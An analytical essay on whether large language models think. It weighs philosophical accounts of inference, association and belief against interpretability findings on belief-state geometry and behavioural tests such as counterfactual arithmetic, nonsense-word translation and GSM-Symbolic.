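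Cameron Buckner requires even less. He sees inference as a refined form of association, in which an animal judges a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe. A lioness who can't see the difference attacks and gets kicked, but she has still made an inference.

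Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would be the hardest for a model to satisfy. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that networks of this type don't link variables to values in the way such rules require, and have limited ability to recombine parts. These findings concern older models. Even a model with sentence-like states might not qualify, because the structure of each state would also have to cause the transition to the next.

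### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world. They count association as a kind of thinking. If the word "unscrupulous" makes you think of lawyers, you have had a thought, even though you haven't inferred anything.

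A test based on Mandelbaum's work helps identify associative transitions between thoughts. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. From then on, the smell makes them feel sick. Learning that the fish had poison on it doesn't help, because the association doesn't respond to reasons. Extinction and counterconditioning can weaken it. Extinction presents one half of the pair repeatedly without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and no food follows. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the pair, as a shock collar does when a dog leaves the yard. If only these two methods can directly change a transition between thoughts, and reasons have no effect on it, the transition is probably associative.

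They then consider four ways of changing what a model does.

A model trained only on the text "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will complete "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers continue pre-training it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will gradually stop doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as extinction.

A model trained on many internet forums may answer users with "that's a stupid question". If human raters give such replies low scores during fine-tuning, the replies disappear. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as counterconditioning, because a low score discourages behaviour much as an unpleasant experience does.

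**Changed settings.** The main example is temperature, a number $T$ that controls how random the choice of the next token is. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_n/T}}$$

With two tokens scored 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at temperature $T = 1$ and 73% at $T = 2$. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you attempt an equation. Such a device would disrupt inferences and associations alike, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A simpler reason to set temperature aside is that the network computes the same scores in that forward pass whatever $T$ is.

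In conversation, a user can give a model an argument and watch its answer change. Whether this change involves thinking is the hard question, and the report's conclusion depends on it.

The results for training show little by themselves. A child may learn long division from ticks and crosses on homework, but the child still learns a procedure. Training can likewise give a network a method of adding as well as stored sums, so the electrode objection also applies to training. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that training is more direct, because a particular output receives a particular penalty. They are right, but a penalty can still change either kind of transition.

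### Can a model respond to a reason?

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation doesn't look like conditioning. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then gives 4, a model will answer 9, apparently having picked up the rule $y = 2x + 1$ from the prompt. They still deny that conversation changes a model by giving it reasons.

Their main argument starts from the fact that a model's weights don't change during a conversation. Suppose a model thinks that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. That is a good reason to drop the claim, but they argue that it can be the model's *own* reason only if the model believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, so it can't gain a new belief during a conversation.

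This argument relies too heavily on lasting beliefs. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories but still follow an argument and change their mind during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. The user's message doesn't change the model's weights, but it does produce new internal states that later tokens depend on. If a passing judgement can be a person's reason for changing an answer, frozen weights don't rule out the same in a model. They do mean that the correction may be gone in the next conversation, which seriously limits what the model can learn from reasons.

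They also consider whether a message could work rationally by directing the model's attention. Drawing on Susanna Siegel, they reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model infers. But we can test whether the model is sensitive to reasons without knowing that it infers.

A single change of mind proves very little, because a chatbot may have learned that apologies usually follow complaints, or that raters like agreement. A better test would use invented facts, so that the model can't recall a stock correction. Suppose the model has read about a chess club and concluded that every member is over sixty. One user objects that Ana is a member and is thirty. Another says that Ben is thirty and isn't a member. A third just says that the model is wrong. Only Ana is a counterexample, although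 the remark about Ben uses nearly the same words. A model that gives in to any objection will drop the claim in all three cases, while one that responds to the reason will drop it only for Ana. It should also withdraw anything it had inferred from the claim, such as the conclusion that every member qualifies for a pensioner's ticket, and keep its other conclusions.

If a model did this reliably across many clubs and wordings, its behaviour would be hard to explain as association in the lutefisk sense, because relevant information would have changed the transition. The model might still be using a clever shortcut, so experimenters would need to check whether an internal state that carries the information about Ana controls the change. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the early visual system makes inferences to interpret what reaches the eye, but we don't say that the person makes them.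 An inference inside a model might likewise not be the model's own. That worry is weaker when the model goes on to state, defend and use the conclusion.

### Thinking as compression

"The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", James Somers's essay for *The New Yorker*, starts from a definition of thinking centred on prediction rather than inference. Somers attributes it partly to Eric Baum's 2003 book *What is Thought?*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, summarises the definition as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. Somers finds this similar to how language models predict the next token. He doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but he treats understanding as a kind of thinking that people undervalue.

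Compression matters because it distinguishes understanding how something works from listing cases. A table of how far a stone has fallen after each tenth of a second needs a new entry for every new time. The formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ replaces the table and covers times nobody has measured. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* similarly describes compression as basically the history of science. Block's machine doesn't think on this definition, because it stores every conversation in full.

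The definition is too broad. A weather-forecasting program uses a compressed model of the atmosphere to predict rain, and few people would say it thinks. A defender of the definition can accept that thinking comes in degrees, or require a model that covers many subjects and that the system can apply to new problems. A language model would do much better than a weather program on either version, provided it has compressed facts about the world and not just patterns of wording.

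Newport objects that a trained model can't run experiments, want anything or update a model of its world, because the same unchanging network produces every word. He is responding to the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had compared language models to babies that will one day become conscious. Newport praises Somers and agrees that a fixed network can contain a good deal of understanding. His objection would count against the compression view only if thinking required a model that can be revised. Even then, a network could use its internal states to track a changing situation, such as the position in a board game. The program around a model can also let it experiment by writing code, running it and revising it after seeing the errors.

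### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split the question into whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

For representation, they collect five conditions from rival theories:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
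- Those states help cause the system's behaviour.
- Reasoning with them follows familiar patterns, such as those we use to explain what people do.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They owe their ability to carry information to a process of selection, as biological traits do to evolution.

They argue that language models meet all five, relying mostly on studies of models' internals. A 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also replies to the "stochastic parrot" argument that a system trained only to predict words can't comprehend them. They say this argument may rule out too much, because vision programs also learn by recognising patterns, and people often credit those with representing features of the world.

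A map in a drawer represents a town but has no beliefs about it, so representation isn't enough for belief. Beliefs also combine with desires to guide action. If you believe your umbrella is in the hall and you want it, you will tend to go there. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find that its behaviour in games suggests it has goals, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

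How much this matters depends on whether thinking requires desires. Someone absorbed in a proof may have no plan to use the result, though they have many other plans. If thinking needs only representations and the right transitions between them, a model could think without stable goals. But if every thought has to belong to a system of beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein's open question also leaves open whether models think.

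### Arguments from a missing ingredient

Many sceptical arguments rest on the claim that models lack something that thought or language requires. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models lack a speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she intended must help determine what her words mean.

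Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and only the speaker's intention settles which convention applies. They argue that models lack such intentions, partly because models train on text alone and have no information about the things words refer to. They conclude that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, although people can still learn true things from them.

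Other philosophers think a model could borrow its meanings from people. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because they got the name from others. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this defence and compares reading ChatGPT's answers to reading the future in sheep's livers. The comparison is poor, because you can learn a lot about a theorem from ChatGPT's account of it, but nothing about the future from a sheep's liver.

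Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, models could still think, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't claim otherwise. Thoughts can't all get their meaning from earlier intentions, because an intention is itself a thought and would need an earlier intention of its own. Their argument would matter most for written reasoning, because if those words have no literal meaning, any thinking must get its content from the model's internal states. Researchers can also partly test the claim that models lack intentions. An internal state that distinguished the animal bat from the cricket bat and controlled what the model went on to write would be at least a candidate for the missing intention.

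Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call arguments of this kind a "game of lacks" and discuss eight things models are said to lack, including a body, pleasure and a concept of truth. One can reply to such an argument by denying that thinking requires the ingredient or that models lack it. One can also argue in reverse that if thinking requires the ingredient and ChatGPT thinks, then ChatGPT must have it.

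The backwards version is only as good as the evidence that ChatGPT thinks. Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and they take this as a reason to credit it with understanding, beliefs and desires. But if two systems can give the same answers by different processes, such observations aren't enough by themselves. Their argument about errors is more convincing. Children give irrelevant answers and adults remember things that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to deny that we have minds just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. We may learn a lot about how a model works from its strange mistakes, but they don't show that it isn't thinking.

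### Which facts would decide it

The accounts call for different evidence, and some are much easier for a model to satisfy than others.

| Account | What would have to be true of a model |
|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | It answers questions and makes suggestions as a thinker would. |
| Somers, following Baum | It predicts by using compressed knowledge of the world, not just of wording. |
| Gottlieb and colleagues, on association | It has states about the world, and one state brings on another. |
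| Buckner | It judges new cases by their similarity to old ones and adjusts to context. |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | It has states with sentence-like structure, and rules act on that structure. |
| Boghossian | It takes its premises to support its conclusion, and draws the conclusion for that reason. |
| Stoljar and Zhang | Most of its conclusions about the world have support from its evidence. |
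| Goldstein and Levinstein, on belief and desire | It represents the world and has stable dispositions to act. |

Cappelen and Dever would already count current chatbots as thinking. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right about representation, chatbots would probably also count as thinking on the compression and associative views, and might on Buckner's account. On Boghossian's account and on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, the verdict depends on how a model moves from one state to the next, which a correct answer doesn't reveal. The verdict could also differ between tasks. A model might add numbers by a general rule but choose a greeting by association, in which case it would be making inferences only when it adds.

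## What predicting human text requires

Some people argue that language models must think because developers train them to predict human text. They reason that human thinking produced the text, so a program could predict it well only by tracing that thinking. This could mean that a good predictor needs information about what went on in the writer, or that it has to go through the same steps as the writer. The first claim is much easier to defend.

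### Predictors and imitators

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), argued that predicting a writer is harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. Similarly, a model predicting the write-up of an experiment has to predict the results, which the scientists only had to report.

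Human mistakes are also harder to predict than to make, because a writer makes an error without trying, while a predictor has to work out which error is coming. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play them, mistakes included, without having to be as error-prone herself.

He concluded that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, and that models would probably not think as people do, because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human.

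The conclusion about ability is sound, and even some of his critics accept it, but the conclusion about method is weaker. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that whether models think differently depends on whether their task is different, not whether it is harder. Even a different task can favour the human method. Suppose a pupil who always forgets to carry adds 347 and 586 and writes 823. The simplest way to predict this answer is to add each column without carrying, as the pupil did. Predicting random slips would take an enormous amount of knowledge about the pupil, and a model of limited size would gain little by trying.

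We also can't conclude much about a model that predicts imperfectly from how hard perfect prediction would be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program can ignore the code, play at random and still win a third of its games.

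Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting it. Suppose we want to forecast how a news story will turn out. We could have the model predict the outcome directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano thought each approach had advantages, because models know things about news that people don't, while human reasoning steps are useful for most tasks. He expected the question to remain empirical until models became far more capable.

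The comparison is harder to interpret now that developers also reward models for correct answers. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote in 2024 that questions about a model trained only to predict human text had become academic. Those questions still matter for anyone who argues that a model must think, or can't, just because it was trained to predict text.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. Alexander argues that prediction similarly describes how a model came to be, not what its thoughts are about.

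His best example is predicting where a line of text will break, which really is a prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude does this and found that it represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. This computation is very different from looking up how often a line break follows a particular token.

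The analogy with evolution doesn't show that thought is present, however, since evolution produced sneezing as well as algebra.

### Estimating something the text never mentions

Suppose a model reads pages of sums, with each page written by one person. Half the writers are careful and get 99% of their sums right, and the other half are careless and get 60% right. The model isn't told which kind of writer produced a page, but it has to predict whether the next sum on that page will be right.

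At the top of the page, the odds that the writer is careful are even. A careful writer is $0.99/0.60 = 1.65$ times as likely as a careless one to get a sum right, so each right sum multiplies the odds by 1.65. Each wrong sum divides them by $0.40/0.01 = 40$. After two right sums the odds are about 2.72 to 1, a probability of 0.73 that the writer is careful. The probability that the next sum is right is then

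$$0.731 \times 0.99 + 0.269 \times 0.60 \approx 0.885,$$

or about 0.89. If the page opens with a wrong sum instead, the probability that the writer is careful drops to 0.02, and the next sum is right with probability 0.61. It would take eight right sums in a row to bring the odds back to even or better.

The best possible predictor therefore behaves as if it were estimating how careful the writer is, although no page mentions it. But a program could get the same numbers by counting. Here are the typical counts for 20,000 writers:

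| Sums so far | Writers with this record | Those who get the next sum right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 15,900 | 0.80 |
| One right | 15,900 | 13,401 | 0.84 |
| Two right | 13,401 | 11,863 | 0.89 |
| One wrong | 4,100 | 2,499 | 0.61 |

A program that reads the last column predicts exactly as well as one that divides the writers into careful and careless, so predicting well doesn't show which method a system uses.

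The methods differ in the storage they need and in how far they extend. Only the numbers of right and wrong sums matter here, so a table for up to a hundred sums needs 5,151 rows. If writers get tired and start making more mistakes, the order matters too, and there are about $10^{30}$ possible records of a hundred sums. If careless writers also misspell more words, a program that estimates carefulness can use the same estimate to predict spelling, while a program that uses a table needs another table. If both predictions depend on one internal state, changing that state should change both.

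### Hidden states in small transformers

Researchers can test for such estimates with artificial text whose source they know completely. They often use a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. A reader sees only the tokens. The best a reader can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update it as follows when a token $x$ arrives:

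$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For each pair of states, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance that the source emits $x$ while moving from the first to the second. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The careful and careless writers are a simple case in which the state never changes. A correct sum turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.495, 0.30), which rescales to (0.62, 0.38), and another correct sum gives (0.73, 0.27). Such a row of probabilities is called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that anyone holds a belief.

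Predicting a sequence can be harder than generating it, because a source needs only its current state to produce the next token, while a reader has to work out what that state is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source with five hidden states for which the best predictor has to distinguish 36 belief states.

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token from such sources. One source had three hidden states and three tokens, so each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. According to the theory, the points for this source form an intricate fractal. The network's final layer represented each position with 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to look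 for a plane in that 64-dimensional space on which the network's internal states corresponded to the correct belief states, and they found the fractal on that plane.

A regression with 64 input variables can find patterns that mean very little, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief state went with which input made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

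The source with five hidden states emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A network that represented only the next prediction would not need to distinguish these states. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network retained information that it would need only for later predictions. No single layer held all of this information, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the layers.

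These experiments don't show that a network recovers the actual source. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream of tokens. If half of the careless writers are bored and half are tired, and both groups make exactly the same mistakes, a network can't learn to tell the groups apart, however much text it is trained on. Distinguishing two causes improves a network's predictions only when they lead to different text.

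It also doesn't determine how a network must store the information. Someone has built a network by hand that predicts the bit source perfectly without laying out its belief states linearly. Trained networks do use the linear layout, but this is an empirical finding about training, not a mathematical necessity. The 2024 experiments used only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they didn't test whether the networks carry out the update rule.

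Later work covers some of this. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building estimates by moving information within the space of estimates, and notes that recurrent networks, an older design, show the same geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) states the theory for a more general class of sources.

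The most relevant extension uses ordinary language models that had not been trained on these sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The prompts contained only letters such as F, Q and V, so the language models had to infer the pattern from the string itself. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

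At that point, the predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. With a three-letter alphabet, a table of every four-letter sequence has only 81 rows. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reach this accuracy with such a rule, so they examined the models' internal states. In the best layer for each combination of model and source, a linear regression recovered the correct belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the internal states held information about the belief state that next-token probabilities couldn't account for.

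Over the last ten letters, they also replaced the part of the internal state that encoded one belief state with the encoding of another. The model's predictions shifted towards those that fit the new belief state and away from those that fit the text it had actually read. Inserting a random belief state didn't produce the shift towards the target. This is good evidence that the encoded information affects the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses the whole estimate, because the part that determines the next token may have caused the shift by itself. The researchers also chose sources that the models predict well, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

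Nobody can write down the hidden states behind a newspaper article, so we can't check a model's internal states against them. There would also be far too many for a network to store separately, so any estimate of them would have to be compressed. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that this estimate might describe the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, which the text so far narrows down. If a text begins by claiming that rutabagas are sentient and goes on to offer the best evidence for it, a model has to predict what else such an author is likely to believe to continue the text plausibly, even though the belief is false and rare. The experiments with letters make this account more credible by showing that models can track a hidden cause, but those causes are far simpler than an author's beliefs.

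### Text as a residue of thought

Sceptics can reply that writing records only the result of thinking. A finished paragraph usually omits the ideas its author rejected and the experience that made one example seem better than another. If the text doesn't contain this information, training on the text can't recover it.

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the related idea that two people could think quite differently and still publish identical texts. TsviBT argues that readers would have good reason to treat the two texts differently, because people read partly to learn what the writer believes and why, and how the writer would answer further questions. TsviBT concludes that a model's text has no mental states of this kind behind it, so people shouldn't publish it as though somebody wrote it.

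As with Block's machine, different processes can give the same output, but this doesn't show that a model produces text without thinking. In the comments, TsviBT grants that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar, for choosing between synonyms and for facts such as Baghdad being the capital of Iraq. But TsviBT thinks they lack the deeper machinery for creating new concepts, which original science requires. This claim is narrower than the essay's conclusion. One commenter replied that GPT-5 had worked through a science problem, writing code and correcting itself. TsviBT answered that this wasn't the kind of investigation that leads to new concepts.

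Another commenter asked whether two posts would lose their value if a model turned out to have written them. A number that disproves a famous conjecture would be worth as much as before, since anyone can check it, but a collection of interviews with war veterans would be worthless. The essay is right about the interviews, but the reason is that no veteran said those things, which would be true however much the model had thought. TsviBT similarly writes that even if models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

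The essay also undermines the strongest version of the residue argument. TsviBT says that word choice, emphasis and argument structure all reveal how a writer thinks. If so, text preserves some information about thought, and the dispute is about how much.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate a limit for one kind of thought, the meaning a speaker intends. Let $M$ be that meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, which includes the surroundings and any earlier conversation. With $H$ for uncertainty, as before, the uncertainty that remains after hearing only the utterance has two parts:

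$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The last term is what the context would add. It is large when the speaker relies on the situation, as when someone points at a shelf and says "that one". If there are $n$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one from the utterance can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2 (n-1)},$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The limit applies to any system that gets only the utterance, however much text it trained on.

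The test used 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so someone can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" without "you". About 20% of the lines had a dropped pronoun. The calculated ceiling for identifying the pronoun across all the lines was 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures). A rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85. Decoders that used the internal states of six language models, three of which had also been trained on images, did little better.

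The theorem is correct, but it limits chatbots less than the title suggests. A person who saw only one subtitle would have the same limit. Earlier conversation counts as context, and a chatbot usually has plenty of it. If a prompt described a dinner and then quoted the question about chewing gum, the missing "you" would be obvious. The limit matters most for things that people never put into words because everyone present can see them.

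In the example of the sums, two right answers leave much doubt about the writer, and fifty would leave almost none. But more text will never distinguish the bored writers from the tired ones. Both sides of the dispute about residue can therefore be right about different features of a writer's thought.

### What a language model is a model of

If a language model succeeds because it models something, it might be modeling the world, the abilities people use when they write, or just the collection of texts. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that it models the texts. His argument depends on format, which is how a system structures information, as opposed to what the information is about. A list puts its items in a single order, while a tree or a network can hold richer relations, such as one phrase inside another. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, "to the cabinet"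 is a unit within the larger phrase, which a list of words doesn't show.

According to Klein, cognitive science has established that people need such richer formats for language. He argues that transformers support list-like formats at best, so these models can't be using or modelling the human capacity. He suggests that they learn shortcuts that imitate simple rule-following machines, but grants that they must still represent facts about linguistic structure in some form.

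The basic format alone doesn't easily support so strong a conclusion. A computer's memory is one long row of numbered cells, yet programmers build trees in it by storing one cell's number in another. Klein discusses derived formats of this kind and accepts that the brain may build its maps that way. His argument therefore needs to show that a trained transformer can't do the same. He also limits the argument to very simple models, with examples from the first GPT, and says in a note that he isn't entirely happy with the draft.

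Even if Klein is right about format, that would only mean that language models process language differently from people, not that they don't think. Klein doesn't mean to belittle the models. He describes language as a "discourse machine", a technology for making new language out of old in a given context, which people and models have learned to use in different ways.

The three candidates also overlap more than they seem to. To predict a page of sums well, a system needs the correct answers, which are facts of arithmetic, and an estimate of how often people make mistakes, which it can learn only from the texts. In a board game such as Othello, the position on the board determines which moves are legal, so researchers have looked for a representation of the position inside networks trained only on lists of moves. Any program that reproduces a book of tide tables is a model of the tables, and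 one that does so by calculating the positions of the sun and moon is also a model of the tides.

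## Evidence from behaviour

A program that looks up tides in a stored table has no answer for a day missing from the table, but one that calculates tides does. Similarly, experimenters can test whether a language model is recalling an answer or working it out. They take a problem that the model gets right and change something that shouldn't matter to anyone working it out, such as the wording, a rule or how common the answer is. If accuracy drops, the model was probably relying on whatever they changed, unless the new problem is also harder. Much of the argument about these tests is over whether the changes make the problem harder.

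Psychologists face a similar difficulty with babies and animals, which can't explain their answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for adapting these psychologists' methods to AI.

### Text with nonsense in place of the content words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random, pronounceable nonsense. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed". One sentence from an unpublished text became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". By itself this could mean almost anything, but given the rest of the passage, which was just as garbled, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". In the original, he dragged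 a second chair.

The best examples are posts too recent to be in the training data. One was an ESPN item about an American football trade, which the researchers tested on the day it came out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recovered that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and that a team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. The garbled version still contained the numbers and the dollar sign, which are strong clues. The model named the wrong teams and described seven years of mediocrity as steady growth.

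Another post came from a shopper who had tasted Dutch breakfast bacon and was worried that it wasn't safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 recovered the shopper's worry and the unclear label, but identified the product as the seasoning MSG. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 changed its answer to Dutch smoked beef.

A model can't have stored translations of these posts, because both the posts and the nonsense words were new. But it may well have stored a great deal about how football stories and food-safety questions usually go, and fitted the garbled text to that. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this pattern matching, which they see as an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. So far they have published selected examples and a plot of similarity scores for 150 passages, with full results to follow. A translation might get a high similarity score just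 for being about the right subject.

Another test used an older passage about American law, with every content word replaced by "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the point that federal law overrides state law. It also identified Massachusetts correctly, though it wrote about cigarettes where the original had hearing aids. It may have memorised the passage or drawn on information about real disputes over tobacco in that state. This uncertainty makes the fresh posts better evidence.

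### The same task under a different rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks, including two-digit addition. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and you carry nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35, you first add 7 and 5. That makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63 instead of 62. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though perhaps slowly.

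GPT-4 attempted a thousand sums in each base. The table shows the percentage it got right when answering directly, when prompted to think step by step, and when also given sixteen worked examples.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | With 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

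Wu and colleagues checked whether the model had misunderstood the instruction by also asking it for the number that comes after a given one in each base. It got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. Difficulty also explains the pattern poorly, because GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ordinary arithmetic. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these are more common in its training text.

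Other tasks showed similar drops. When GPT-4 judged whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal, it got 88% right with the usual starting position. With the knights and bishops swapped, it got 54% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although it had correctly stated where the swapped pieces started.

These results show that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiarity, but not that it relied on familiarity alone. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers in base 10, few enough for a model to memorise, so its perfect score there proves little. The last column is better evidence, because sixteen examples raised accuracy from 39% to 88% even though they contain only a tiny fraction of the possible base-9 sums. GPT-4 couldn't have copied most of those answers from the prompt, so it probably had some general method that it didn't reliably use when given only the instruction.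 *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes the study as evidence that models can't carry knowledge over to a new kind of task, but this improvement makes that conclusion too strong. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

Small models still had this weakness in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on problems whose premises contradict well-known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning, but they are far smaller than the leading systems.

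### Altered school sums

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems. From each template they generated 50 versions with different names and numbers but the same solution steps.

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that some models might have seen the original problems in training, and hypothesised that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning.

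The evidence for these smaller drops is shaky. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under the statistical assumptions some critics prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on small open models, with mixed results. For Gemma-7b, the original study reported a fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, but the repeat found a fall of only 48.0% to 47.7%. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the repeat found a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%, which was larger than in the original study.

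Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. The longest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Gemma2-9b-it dropped to 41.8% on the longest problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview still scored 94.0%. The drop is weak evidence against reasoning, because the longer problems are harder. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones.

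The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant remark to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, accuracy fell to 63.1% for GPT-4o, to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, a small model.

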